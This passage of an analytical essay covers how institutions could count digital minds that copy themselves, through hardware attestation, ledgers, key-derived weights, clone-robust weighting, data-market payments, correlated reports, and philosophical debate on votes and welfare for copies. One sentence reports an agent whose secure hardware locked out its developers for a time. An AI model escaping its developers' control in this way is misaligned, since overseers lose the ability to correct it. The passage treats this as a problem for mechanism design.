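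A secure chip can generate a key internally and sign messages without revealing the key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Some chips can also sign a fingerprint of the program they are running, which is called attestation. A registry can then check that a particular program is running on a particular chip.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that without secure hardware, nobody can ensure that only one instance is running, because anyone who has the weights can run many copies. If Ana's key is in a secure chip, a copy of her on another computer can't sign as Ana. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, mentions an agent called tee_hee_he, whose secure hardware held the keys to its accounts and locked out even its developers for a time. The remaining risks he lists include attacks that break into such hardware.

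But Ana's copy can use another chip, which has its own genuine certificate. The registry then receives two valid signatures from two different chips, just as it would from two unrelated minds. Cloud computing systems already issue short-lived certificates in a similar way, and thousands of instances of one agent can each receive a valid one. Otsuka and colleagues note that such a certificate shows that a trusted process is running but doesn't guarantee what it will do.

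The institution could also require that only Ana's chip be able to decrypt her weights. *Toward Web 4.0* describes a proposed Ethereum standard that lets developers use secure hardware to encrypt an agent's model. This would prevent anyone from copying the weights off the chip, but it wouldn't account for copies made earlier, such as a backup from training. The chip can sign a statement about the file it holds, but it can't detect copies on other computers.

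Tying a mind to one chip also causes practical problems. Large models run on many chips at once, and their operators move them between data centres. If Ana can run only on one chip, she is lost when it fails. If the operator may restore her from a backup and give her a new key, somebody has to confirm that the old chip has stopped working. Otherwise Ana can pretend that it failed and keep both keys.

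### One action per key

A shared ledger can limit how a key is used without identifying its holder. Suzuki built an example on a test version of the Solana blockchain. For each agent, the ledger stores a counter and a fingerprint of the agent's current state. Every new action must be signed with the agent's key and start from the recorded state. Once the ledger accepts an action, the state changes, which invalidates any rival action that started from the old state.

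Suzuki tested this by sending two versions of the same step at the same time. The ledger accepted the first to arrive, which moved the agent from step 3 to step 4, and rejected the other. If Ana and her copy use the same key, they therefore count as one participant, as would a thousand copies.

Suzuki's ledger sets the order of actions but not how often an agent may act. Ana could submit her next step as soon as the ledger accepted the last one. For a vote, the institution would have to add a rule that each key may cast only one ballot per voting period.

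The voting system would also need a rule for copies that disagree. If the first ballot counts, the fastest copy decides. If later ballots replace earlier ones, the copy that waits longest decides. If two conflicting ballots cancel each other, any copy can void the shared vote, and so can a thief who has stolen the key.

The ledger also enforces its limit only within its own records. Suzuki acknowledges that the same key can be registered under a different program or on a different blockchain, where it builds a separate history. These duplicates are easy to find because they share a public key, so institutions that compare their lists could still count them as one voice, but comparing lists doesn't help if a copy of the mind gets a new key.

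Limiting each key to one voice can also give some minds too little influence. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, about 46% of organisations run their agents on shared access keys, and only about 22% treat agents as having their own identities. If an organisation's agents all used one key, they would share one vote, even if they were different minds with different interests.

### Weights computed from the key

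In the three methods so far, the key is separate from the mind, so a copy can discard one key and obtain another. Suzuki's August 2026 construction removes this separation by computing a neural network's weights from its secret key.

A standard function turns the 32-byte key into 416 weights. The same key always produces the same weights, and different keys produce unrelated ones. Registration works as follows:

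1. The operator computes a public key and the weights from the secret key.
2. The operator sends the ledger the public key, a fingerprint of the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof that both come from the same secret.
3. The ledger checks the proof and opens a record for that public key, unless one already exists.

Every later step carries another proof, which shows that a network with the registered weights produced the new state from the old one. When Suzuki replaced the weights of a registered agent, the ledger rejected the next step. In his main test, one agent completed 166 steps over 2.36 days without a rejection. Each proof took about 39 seconds on a graphics processor.

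This construction stops Ana's copy from registering again in the same registry. The copy can't reuse her key, because that key already has a record. It can't use a new key, because the registry would require weights computed from the new key, and Ana's weights are different. Changing a few weights would defeat a simple fingerprint, but it doesn't help here, because the altered weights wouldn't match any key the copy could present.

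However, the network can't learn. Its weights are effectively random numbers that stay fixed, and ordinary training would break their connection to the key. Suzuki chose this design to study identity separately from ability. An extension lets the agent replace its weights with a new set computed from the same key, but the new set is just as random.

Suzuki suggests that a later version could record each learning step along with a proof that the agent carried it out correctly. A trained network could then show an unbroken history back to its key. But someone could start another network from a new key and train it to imitate Ana. This network would have different weights and its own valid history, even if it behaved almost exactly like her.

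Model size is another obstacle. Suzuki expects the computation needed for a proof to grow roughly in proportion to the arithmetic in each step, once that arithmetic accounts for most of the total. Large language models have billions of weights, compared with 416 in his model. He also sketches a version for agents built on language models, in which the identity belongs to a signed record of the agent's prompts and memories, while the underlying model may change. It's hard to see how that version would stop a copy from taking the same memories and starting a new record under a new key.

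The construction also doesn't limit how many networks one operator can register. An operator can create any number of keys and register a different random network for each, and the registry would correctly accept them all as different networks.

Finally, everything depends on keeping the key secret. In Suzuki's tests the key was stored unencrypted on one computer, and anyone who copied it would have had full control of the agent. The owner cannot recover from such a theft, because the thief can compute everything the owner can. Suzuki proposes secure hardware, or splitting the key among several computers so that none ever holds all of it. Either would make the key harder to steal, but an agent that could sign freely could still sign on behalf of anyone it chose.

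### One voice per key and one registration per mind

An institution can limit each key to one vote using only its own records. When a ballot arrives, the institution checks whether the same key has already been used to vote. This works no matter how many copies of the digital mind hold the key or where they are running.

To register each mind only once, the institution would have to know that no copy of Ana is registered under another key. Her signature, a certificate for her chip and a statement from her owner can't show this, because all of them would be equally valid if a registered copy existed. Suzuki's construction rules out a second registration of the same network, but only within one registry and for a small network that can't be trained. On present evidence, nobody can do the same for a trained mind.

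An institution might come closer to proving that each mind is registered only once by admitting only minds trained from the start inside sealed hardware, with outside inspectors present. This would exclude every mind whose weights had ever been on an ordinary disk. It would also require trusting the inspectors and the hardware manufacturer.

One voice per key is still enough when a member's influence comes from something attached to the key that can't be copied with the mind, such as a deposit. If shares are proportional to deposits, a copy that registers under a new key without a deposit receives nothing.

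Under equal division, a copy of a digital mind receives a full share, as any extra name does. The ledger's limit of one registration per key doesn't prevent this because the copy has its own key.

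## Discounting duplicates by how similar they are

An institution that can't tell whether two accounts belong to copies of one mind may still notice that they are nearly identical. It could then have them split a single share of influence, or weight, instead of counting them separately. This requires a way to measure how similar two participants are, but no certificates or owners.

### Sharing weight among neighbours

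Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, developed weights that discount similar tasks in benchmarks, the sets of tasks on which researchers test AI models. If a benchmark contains ten nearly identical tasks, a plain average favours models that are good at that kind of task. Berriaud and Wattenhofer treat each task as a point in a metric space, where the distance between two points measures how much the tasks differ. A weighting function gives every point in a finite set a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

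Their axioms require every weight to be positive, and also require the following:

- **Symmetry.** If points can swap places without changing any distances, they get equal weights.
- **Clone fairness.** Points that nearly coincide get nearly equal weights. For any gap in weight the designer is willing to tolerate, there is a distance below which no two points exceed it, whatever other points are in the set.
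- **Continuity.** Moving the points slightly changes their weights only slightly.
- **Locality.** Adding a near-copy of one point barely changes the weights of points beyond a fixed distance from it.

Their construction draws a ball of radius r around each point. Where balls overlap, their points split the overlapping space equally, and a point's weight is its fraction of all the space covered. Suppose three points lie on a line at 0, 0.2 and 5, and r is 1, so each ball is an interval of length 2. The first two balls overlap over a length of 1.8, and each has 0.2 to itself, so the first two points get 1.1 each. The third gets 2. The balls cover 4.2 in total, so the weights are 26.2%, 26.2% and 47.6%.

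| Distance between the first two points | Weight of each | Weight of the third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 26.2% | 47.6% |
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Without the second point, the other two would have 50% each. An exact copy therefore takes half of its original's weight and none of the distant point's. It gains more weight only as it moves away from the original.

### Why the weights must change smoothly

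A simpler rule would sort the points into clusters and give each cluster the same weight. If points less than 1 apart form a cluster, the first two points together get half the weight when they are 0.99 apart and two thirds when they are 1.01 apart, so a cheat would place her copy just past the threshold. Under the ball rule, the same move raises the pair's weight only from 59.9% to 60.1%. Rules that recognise only exact copies are even easier to defeat, because any change to the copy is enough.

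Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed weighting each point by the size of the region that lies closer to it than to any other point. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that this can give close neighbours very different weights. If the three points lie in a region from −1 to 6, the points at 0 and 0.2 get weights of 16% and 36%.

A designer might also want a group of near-copies to keep exactly the weight their original had. This conflicts with symmetry and clone fairness. Suppose one point lies far from three others that are packed closely together. The three should then share half the weight. If they are equally far apart, symmetry gives them a sixth each. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as copies of one point, so the third gets a quarter and the other two get an eighth each. This holds however tightly we pack the three points, so points that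 almost coincide can get weights of a quarter and an eighth.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore settle for locality, which protects only distant points. Suppose r = 1, Ana is at 0 and Ben is at 1, so each has half the weight. If Ana adds an exact copy of herself, her two accounts together get 55.6%, because three accounts now share the stretch that she used to share equally with Ben. With more copies, her total approaches two thirds, so the rule is Sybil-resistant but not false-name-proof.

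The designer must also supply the distances and either choose a radius or average the weights over several radii. The proofs cover straight-line distance. If distance is measured along a grid, as in city blocks, the same construction can violate symmetry.

### Selling the same data twice

Sellers can also earn money from copies in markets for AI training data. A market can divide a model's value by paying each seller her Shapley value, which is her average contribution over all the orders in which sellers could join. Suppose Ana and Ben hold the same data, and the model is worth 1 with it and nothing without it. Whoever joins first contributes 1, so each receives 1/2. If Ana uploads the data again under another name, each of the three accounts comes first a third of the time, so her two accounts receive 2/3 in total.

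*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that when data has diminishing returns and a duplicate adds nothing to the original, duplicating data never lowers a seller's total Shapley payment and can raise it. In its example with three sellers, one seller contributes 3 if she joins first, 2 on average if she joins second and 1 if she joins last. Each position is equally likely, so she receives 2. If she adds a duplicate, only the account that joins earlier contributes anything. That account is first of the four accounts half the time, second a third of the time and third a sixth of the time, so her payment rises to 3/2 + 2/3 + 1/6, or about 2.33.

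One fix is to pay each seller their Banzhaf value, which is their average contribution to all possible groups of the other sellers, with every group counted equally. A duplicate contributes only to groups that don't include the other copy, which is half of them. Two copies together therefore earn as much as one account, and three earn three quarters as much.

However, these payments don't always add up to the model's value. Under the Banzhaf value, Ana and Ben start with 1/2 each. After Ana adds a duplicate, each account gets 1/4, so she still gets 1/2 in total, but Ben's payment falls by half. If the buyer scales the payments up to distribute the whole value, each account gets 1/3 and Ana again gains from the duplicate.

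Another repair is to reduce Shapley payments for data that resembles other sellers' data. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) mentions an earlier marketplace design that does this, but instead proposes changing how the market calculates the value of each group of sellers.

### Paying for clusters of data

Contributors can also gain by splitting their data between accounts without duplicating any of it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that no rule can pay every account exactly its Shapley value and also be false-name-proof. Suppose Ana and Ben hold data that is worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each receives 1/2. If Ana divides her data between two accounts, the data is worth 1 only when all three accounts contribute, so each account receives 1/3 and Ana gets 2/3.

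Their quotient mechanism pays for clusters of data instead of accounts:

1. It links items that appear to be the same, because they match exactly, have similar numerical representations or come from the same recorded source. Linked items form a cluster.
2. It keeps a representative of each cluster, discarding duplicates, and calculates the Shapley value, or a similar measure, for clusters.
3. It divides each cluster's payment among the accounts that supplied it.

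This is exactly false-name-proof against manipulations that leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged, provided that extra accounts don't increase their owner's share of any cluster. Dividing a cluster's payment equally among its accounts fails this condition when the accounts have different owners, because an owner can claim a larger share by adding accounts, as when a prize is divided by head. Burnat and Davidson prefer to divide payments according to how many distinct items each account supplied, but this requires a fixed rule for deciding who owns a duplicated item.

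They tested the mechanism in a simulated market with eight sellers, each with 60 examples, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The table shows a cheating seller's total payment as a multiple of what she would have earned honestly.

| Manipulation | Shapley value by account | Clusters based on similarity | Clusters based on true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies under two names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
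| Data divided among three names, no copies | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Discounting by similarity removes the gain from near-copies but does nothing against a seller who divides her data without copying it, because the pieces don't resemble each other. Loosening the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 merged the data of unrelated sellers. This raised the payment for near-copies to 1.25 and the payment for divided data to 1.84, which is more than dividing data would earn with no defence.

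The right threshold also depends on the data. In smaller tests with four sellers, the defence worked on a set of images at thresholds of 0.90 and above, but on news articles it worked at 0.90 and below and failed at 0.95. Burnat and Davidson offer a way to estimate a usable range in advance, but it assumes the designer knows what kind of near-copies to expect.

### Matching answers from one source

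Copies can also make a claim look better supported than it is. If ten AI agents give the same answer, they may have made ten separate observations or all read the same document. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a new report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the question beyond the reports already received. Even an honest summary of an earlier report can be one.

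Bara proves that the reports alone can't show whether matching reports are copies or independent. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, each report is right 70% of the time, and two reports both answer yes. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability that the answer is yes is still 70%. If the reports are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so the probability is 49/58, or about 84.5%. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same estimate in both cases, so it is off by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them.

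Several reports based on the same document can be worth more than one report, because each reader may make different mistakes. But more readers can't correct errors in the document itself. If the document's error and each reader's error have the same variance, any number of readers of that document provide at most as much information as two people who each read a different, independent document. If the readers tend to make the same mistakes, the limit is lower.

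To test this, Bara had a small language model read invented memos about fictional companies and estimate each company's revenue. The memos themselves contained errors. A simple method combined the estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. Across 300 companies, the range contained it 94% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. A method that accounted for which reports shared a memo stayed between 85% and 94%. When 16 reports came from 16 separate memos, both methods reached 92.7%.

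The remaining shortfall arose largely because the model tended to repeat its own mistakes. Its reading errors on the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72, and correcting for this brought the figure to between 94% and 95.3%. Bara chose to test this correction after seeing the simpler method fall short, but he estimated the correlation on separate data.

Another experiment tested whether a filter that groups reports with similar-looking explanations could identify shared sources. For each of 200 companies, four reports were based on either one memo or four different memos. A program then replaced the written explanations with standard text, in either similar or different wording, and left the estimates unchanged. Using different rather than similar wording raised the average number of groups by 1.43, while using four memos rather than one raised it by 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable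 from zero.

At every similarity threshold, the filter either wrongly merged at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or wrongly separated at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo. Bara designed the wording to mislead the filter, so these rates don't show how often such filters fail in practice. The experiments also used only one main model and one kind of document.

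### Faked differences and honest agreement

A cheat can make her copies look different by adding noise, and this works better when similarity is measured in many dimensions. On a line, moving a copy by a fifth of the radius leaves 90% of its interval overlapping the original's. In 100 dimensions, the same move leaves only about 31% overlapping, so the two accounts cover almost 1.7 times as much space as one. The representations in Burnat and Davidson's tests of images and news articles have 512 and 384 dimensions. A larger radius would catch more disguised copies, but it would also make more unrelated participants share their weight.

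Weighting by similarity can give a cheat more influence than counting accounts would. Suppose an institution compares members by their writing style, and 99 honest members write almost identically. Ana registers ten accounts with ten very different styles and has them all vote the same way. If each account had one vote, she would have about 9% of the votes. Under the ball rule, she has about 91% of the weight, because the honest members together get only about as much weight as one of her accounts.

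Comparing ballots instead of writing styles would stop her from spreading out accounts that vote alike, but it would also penalise honest agreement. If 99 people vote for one option and one person votes for another, each side gets half the weight. The outcome would again depend on which opinions are present, regardless of how many people hold them, as it does under false-name-proof voting rules.

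Honest sellers face the same problem. Burnat and Davidson point out that two accounts with identical data look the same whether they belong to one person or to two people who collected the data separately. If a rule splits one payment equally between the accounts, two independent sellers each get half, even though each did the full work of collecting the data. Whether it is fair to split one payment between two copied minds depends on whether each has interests of its own.

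Bara's alternative is to record where each report came from and discount reports that share a source, however they are worded. This avoids penalising independent observers who agree, but it gives participants a reason to hide a common source, because their reports count for more when they seem independent. Bara leaves open how to design a rule under which nobody gains by hiding a source.

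## Institutions for minds that can copy themselves

A rule that makes two copies split one share may wrong them if each has its own interests. Most philosophers who have written on the subject begin with the opposite risk, that counting every copy in full gives copies too much.

### If every copy counts

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) start from the fact that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. Population growth that would take humans several centuries could take digital minds a fraction of a human lifetime.

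Many people propose a basic income as a remedy if AI causes mass unemployment, but digital minds that can copy themselves would complicate it. If digital minds have as strong a claim to the income as humans, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live. Payments meant to benefit each mind equally would go mostly to digital minds, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. One vote per mind would also give the fastest-growing group control of the government, including its power over taxes and property.

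As an illustration, they suppose that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. A digital mind would then cost 1/120 as much as a human. Suppose a fund pays all claimants equally and has just enough to support 100 humans. If digital minds multiply until a payment covers only the cost of running one, there will be 12,000 claimants, and each human will receive enough to live on for about three days a year.

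*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people more because they need more, and few people call this unfair, so a government could also pay humans more than digital minds. This answers the charge of discrimination, but total payments would still grow with the number of digital minds. If each claimant receives exactly what it needs, every 120 new digital minds cost as much as one human.

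Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a state would have to favour humans over minds with equal status and greater need, restrict digital minds' reproduction, or both. They suggest that such measures may be acceptable for digital minds if we would accept them for humans. If people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would probably demand a deposit for each child's upkeep or ration permits. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most clones. For example, a creator might have to share her vote with her copies.

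Bostrom and Shulman (2023) make several tentative claims about this in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They argue that reproductive freedom needs adapting for minds with superhuman powers of reproduction, much as campaign finance laws limit the political speech of billionaires. Once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. A universal safety net would need limits on reproduction in the short run as well as the very long run. They also hold that two beings can have equal moral status but different legal powers. For instance, a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them.

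In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Jeff Sebo argued that each copy of a mind that matters morally matters as much as it would if it were the only one, just as a twin matters no less than an only child. His interviewer found it strange that eight billion copies of one mind should have as many votes as the rest of society. Sebo agreed that it feels wrong, but he thought this was because present institutions are poorly suited to the beings they would have to represent, not because the copies matter less.

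In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) is less sure that the value of repeated lives adds up. He imagines scanning the brain of Alice, who is terminally ill, and running the rest of her life as software a billion times on isolated computers. He finds it hard to escape the intuition that these runs are worth less in total than running a billion different people once each. A stronger view is that every run after the first adds no value. A tiny glitch in one run could hardly change its value much, so any discount for identical lives must also apply to nearly identical ones. That requires a measure of how similar two lives are, and Kent notes that some measures might make existing humans count for less because they resemble one another.

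Kent's argument gives little support for discounting copies who are members of an institution. The Alices in his example receive exactly the same inputs and never affect anyone outside, while copies who work, talk and vote in a shared world begin to differ on the first day. Kent also asks whether creating another life is worthwhile, which is a different question from what we owe a mind that already exists.

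### Proposals from the forums

Several of the designs that philosophers discuss also appear in *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong forum discussion that a researcher started on behalf of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The researcher asked how democracy could work among human minds running as software.

One contributor proposed that whenever somebody makes a copy, "electronic or flesh", the creator's voting power should be split between the creator and the copy. Total voting power stays the same, so political outcomes change only when somebody changes their mind. As worded, the rule would also make parents lose part of their vote for each child.

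Another suggestion was to give copies a vote only after they have had time to diverge, just as children wait 18 years to vote. This would stop people from multiplying before an election and merging afterwards. Critics replied that designers could build minds that don't diverge, and that a test of divergence would be easy to cheat.

A third contributor wanted the rights of anyone who makes an illegal copy to pass to the copy. But if someone made 100 copies before being caught, each would get only a hundredth of her vote, property and guaranteed minimum income, which may be too little to survive on.

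Another proposal from the forum gives each person one vote and one unit of moral weight at birth. All later copies must share both and decide among themselves how to divide them. Identical twins each keep a full unit, because nobody can produce adult twins on demand to win a vote.

Splitting one vote among copies of a mind reduces each copy's power over other people but need not make any of them suffer. If 102 copies split one unit of moral weight, however, an official may treat one copy's severe pain as less important than someone else's mild discomfort, even though copying has not made the pain any less severe.

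The best argument for sharing moral weight among copies is that weight gives power when a government spends money wherever it does the most good, because a person who creates more minds then attracts more money. But this argument applies only to things like votes and shares of a limited supply, where what one member gets reduces what others get. A ban on torture protects 102 copies without weakening anybody else's protection, so there is no need to ration it.

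### How far the theorems carry over

The theorems on false names assume that extra identities have no interests of their own and that one agent collects whatever they win. Whether the results hold for real copies of a mind depends on how those copies behave.

Some copies might later merge. *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015) describes a being that splits into a million individuals, claims one vote and one cookie from the dole for each, and then merges back into one. The merged being keeps everything its parts collected, so the theorems apply in full, even if a million real minds existed on the day of the count. This is a problem for ethics because equal rights presuppose individuals who can be counted and who remain distinct over time. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel treats these beings as a counterpart to utility monsters, imaginary creatures that benefit so much from harming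 others that maximising total welfare would favour them.

Under equal division, a creator has no selfish reason to make a copy that keeps what it gets and cares only about itself, because the copy reduces her share along with everyone else's.

Most of the trouble comes from copies that remain separate but share their creator's goals. In an election, the creator benefits from their votes even if they live independent lives, so the voting theorems apply to them. When money is divided, the same problem arises only if the creator cares about the total her lineage receives or the copies spend their shares on her projects. The results on voting therefore apply to real copies more easily than the results on dividing money.

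The same bids can also lead to an efficient or an inefficient outcome, depending on who is behind them. In the auction where a bidder who valued a pair of items at 8 posed as two bidders offering 10 for one item each, he took the pair from a rival who valued it at 10. If the two accounts instead belong to copies that really value one item each at 10, the best outcome is to give each copy its item, for a total value of 20. Selling the items as a single bundle, the simplest defence against false names, would achieve only half of that value.

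### Disloyal copies and loyal ones

Suppose Ana makes a copy of herself, Nora, and after five years they disagree about almost everything. If each lineage gets one vote and the original casts it, Nora has no vote. Sebo thinks that even the different sides of one person's character owe each other a fair compromise when they disagree, and that this applies more strongly to minds that are more clearly distinct.

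Ana and Nora could hold half a vote each. But if the lineage always divides its vote equally among its members, Nora can copy herself and the two Noras will hold two thirds of it, which recreates the original problem on a smaller scale. If each copy's weight instead comes only from its creator, the Noras hold a quarter each and Ana keeps her half. However, weights then shrink with each generation. After ten generations of a single copy each, the newest mind would have 1/1,024 of a vote because of choices that others made.

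Defenders of such a rule can argue that the creator is responsible for this dilution, since she knew that her vote would have to cover more minds. Shulman and Bostrom's test also supports them, because we would probably accept the same rule for humans who could clone themselves. But Nora made none of these choices. Shulman and Bostrom also endorse the principle that how a being came into existence makes no difference to its moral status, and they warn that people once used similar arguments for unequal treatment to justify oppressing other humans.

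The case against counting every copy is strongest when the creator can choose the copies' values. Someone who can decide how 101 new voters will vote in effect casts 101 ballots. An advocate for the copies can answer that parents also shape their children's values, and that nobody takes away a daughter's vote because she agrees with her mother. Shulman and Bostrom add that a programmer has to give a new mind some set of preferences, and there may be no neutral default. A rule that disqualified voters whose values were chosen would exclude every designed mind.

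This shows that a designed mind can have a legitimate claim to a vote, but programmers can still be more dangerous to an election than parents. A parent needs 18 years to raise each new voter and can't be sure how that child will vote. The forum proposal for sharing a vote objects to any method of making voters that is significantly faster, cheaper or more predictable than raising a child.

Votes may also fail to protect the loyal copies themselves, because minds that consent to exploitation might also vote for it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if employers want unusually compliant workers, one such mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, and that informed consent wouldn't reliably prevent this.

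Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that one way to protect outnumbered humans would be to create a large majority of flourishing digital minds that want to uphold that protection. They give reasons to think that engineering this consent may not be wrong. But whoever designed that majority would have the power that limits on voting by clones are meant to keep anyone from having.

### An election, a dividend, a market and a welfare floor

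The four institutions below run into different results, so a designer has to give up something different in each.

In an election, Conitzer's theorem applies to loyal copies. If the organiser admits everybody, doesn't ask where they came from and treats them alike, a voting rule that withstands copying can respond to unanimity but not to majorities. If 99 members favour one of two options and Ana favours the other, her single ballot already reduces the vote to a coin toss, so copies would add nothing. Few electorates would accept this. To let majorities influence the result, they must give copies less than a full vote, limit entry, or require members to disclose whom they were copied from.

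Giving copies a reduced vote does little harm when an election is meant to pool judgements, as on a jury, because copies with the same memories add little information. It does more harm when the election is meant to weigh the interests of those affected, because every copy has as much at stake as anyone else.

No rule for paying a dividend can treat all recipients equally, distribute the full amount and protect against copying. The halving rule would leave a large group with almost nothing. It is most practical to give up equal treatment and take a copy's share out of its creator's.

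No concession is necessary if copies add at least as much to the fund as they draw from it. Suppose 100 members share 10,000 units, so each receives 100. A working copy that adds 100 units in taxes leaves every other member's dividend unchanged, and one that adds more raises it. The conflict arises only with copies that add less than they draw, because they lower the dividend for everyone else.

Real copies also change how we should judge the contest in which ten lineages spend 90% of the pie on copying. That spending is entirely wasted if the 9,000 heads are false names, but if they are minds with lives worth living, it supports those lives, although each mind has almost nothing beyond its running costs.

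In a market, copying a mind doesn't copy its money. If Ana divides 1,000 units of money among herself and 101 copies, they still have 1,000 units between them. When a good is divided in proportion to payments, the group therefore can't buy a larger share than Ana could have bought alone. A market gives up equal treatment, however, because a copy starts with only what its creator gives it. Loyal copies can also still exploit an auction of items that bidders want together, as a single bidder using false names can.

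Copying a digital mind does increase the supply of its skills. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if firms keep producing digital minds as long as it is profitable, wages could fall to the cost of running one more mind, which may be too little to support humans and older digital minds. Theorems on false names don't apply here, because each copy does real work. Lower wages benefit employers and customers but hurt everyone who makes a living from similar work.

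One copy can also damage the market for the rest of its lineage. If 102 copies make a living from the same expertise and one sells all of it to a competitor, the other 101 may lose their income. Bostrom and Shulman suggest restricting such sales, and think closely related copies might hold rights in their intellectual property or reputation collectively, which would limit each copy's freedom to trade.

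A welfare floor that pays a minimum to each claimant rewards copying. The usual fix is to divide one payment among the copies. Copies can share a vote or a dividend this way, but 102 minds can't live on one mind's subsistence. A contributor to *Ideas wanted* asked what would stop somebody who is happy to live at the minimum from making as many copies as possible until the government pays or collapses.

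Free entry is the condition to give up. The deposit that Shulman and Bostrom mention would fund each copy's guaranteed minimum support. If the fund earns 5% a year, a deposit of twenty years' support covers the copy indefinitely, but only minds with savings could then copy themselves.

The state would also have to decide how to treat copies that someone makes without a deposit. Refusing to support them punishes the copies for what their creator did. Supporting them and billing the creator is fairer, but it works only if the state can find the creator and she can pay. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a private computer, report only whether it found a crime, and then discard its memories of the search. This would reduce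 the loss of privacy, but the inspector would still need access to every machine that could run a mind.

The floor's designers also have to decide whether it guarantees that a mind keeps running. Shulman and Bostrom expect obsolete minds to be erased often and replaced with newer ones because of economic pressure. Guaranteeing continued life would make each short-lived worker a permanent expense, but without that guarantee an employer can avoid the expense by deleting the worker.

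### One hundred members and 101 copies

Suppose an assembly has 100 members with one vote each. Ana wants a measure that the other 99 oppose, so she makes 101 copies of herself. If every mind votes, her lineage outvotes the others 102 to 99 and the measure passes.

The measure still passes by 101 to 100 if one copy changes its mind, but fails by the same margin if two do. But relying on copies to become independent is weak protection, because Ana can make more of them. She needs 99 copies if they are all perfectly loyal. If she expects a tenth of them to vote against her, 123 are enough on average, and if she expects 40% to do so, she needs 491. No number is enough if half of them oppose her.

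The table compares this with four designs. In the second row, each original member has deposited 100 units, and Ana divides her deposit equally with her copies. In the third, she divides her vote equally with them. In the last row, the assembly admits two new members a year, and two of Ana's copies get the first two places.

| Votes go to | Lineage's share of votes | Each copy's vote, compared with an ordinary member's | Who is worst off |
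|---|---|---|---|
| Every mind | 50.7% | Equal | The 99 other members |
| Deposits | 1% | 1/102 | Members with little money |
| Lineages | 1% | 1/102 | Copies, especially any that disagree with Ana |
| Registered owners | 1% | None | Copies, and minds that nobody will sponsor |
| Licensed members | 2.9% | Equal for two copies, none for 99 | Copies without a licence |

**Deposits.** Weighting votes by deposits requires no information about who copied whom. But a member who deposits more than 9,900 units can outvote the other 99 without making any copies. Deposits also stop protecting against copying if the copies can earn. Once each of the 101 copies has saved 100 units for its own deposit, the lineage again has 50.7% of the votes. This may be less objectionable than before, since the copies worked for their deposits, but the other 99 are still outvoted.

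**Lineages.** This design keeps the original members equal and lets Ana's copies express different opinions, but it requires a complete record of ancestry. If the other members split 50 to 49 against a measure, Ana's vote for it produces a tie, and a single copy registered as a stranger would break the tie in her favor. Neither a key nor a secure chip would reveal that copy's ancestry.

**Registered owners.** An assembly can identify a mind's owner more easily than its ancestry, but Ana can regain her majority by finding just 99 outsiders who will each sign for one copy. The design also gives the vote to the owner, so a copy whose interests oppose its owner's is worse off than it would be with a hundredth of a vote. It works for software that only carries out its owner's wishes.

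**Licences.** Licensing is the only design that makes any copy a full member without a deposit or a sponsor. Even if Ana won every place, she would not have a majority until the fiftieth year, which would give the others time to respond. But existing members gain a great deal of power, because they can grant licences to minds that agree with them. A contributor to *Ideas wanted* predicted that licensing would produce either a huge majority of copies without rights or an illegal underworld that the government brutally suppresses.

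The assembly could combine several designs by protecting every copy from cruelty, requiring a deposit to fund each copy's minimum support, and dividing votes by lineage. This seems the most defensible combination on the arguments so far, because a copy's basic welfare wouldn't depend on its ancestry and Ana couldn't gain a majority by making minds that agree with her. It would still be unfair to Nora, who stopped agreeing with Ana long ago.

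The assembly could let copies apply for a full vote once they disagree with their original. Every loyal copy would then have a reason to fake a disagreement, and officials would have to judge applicants' politics before letting them vote. A fixed waiting period would avoid that judgement, but all 101 copies, including the loyal ones, would receive full votes when it ended. The assembly could instead give full votes to two copies a year, chosen by lot. Ana's bloc would then grow slowly, but Nora might have to wait more than fifty years for a vote of her own.
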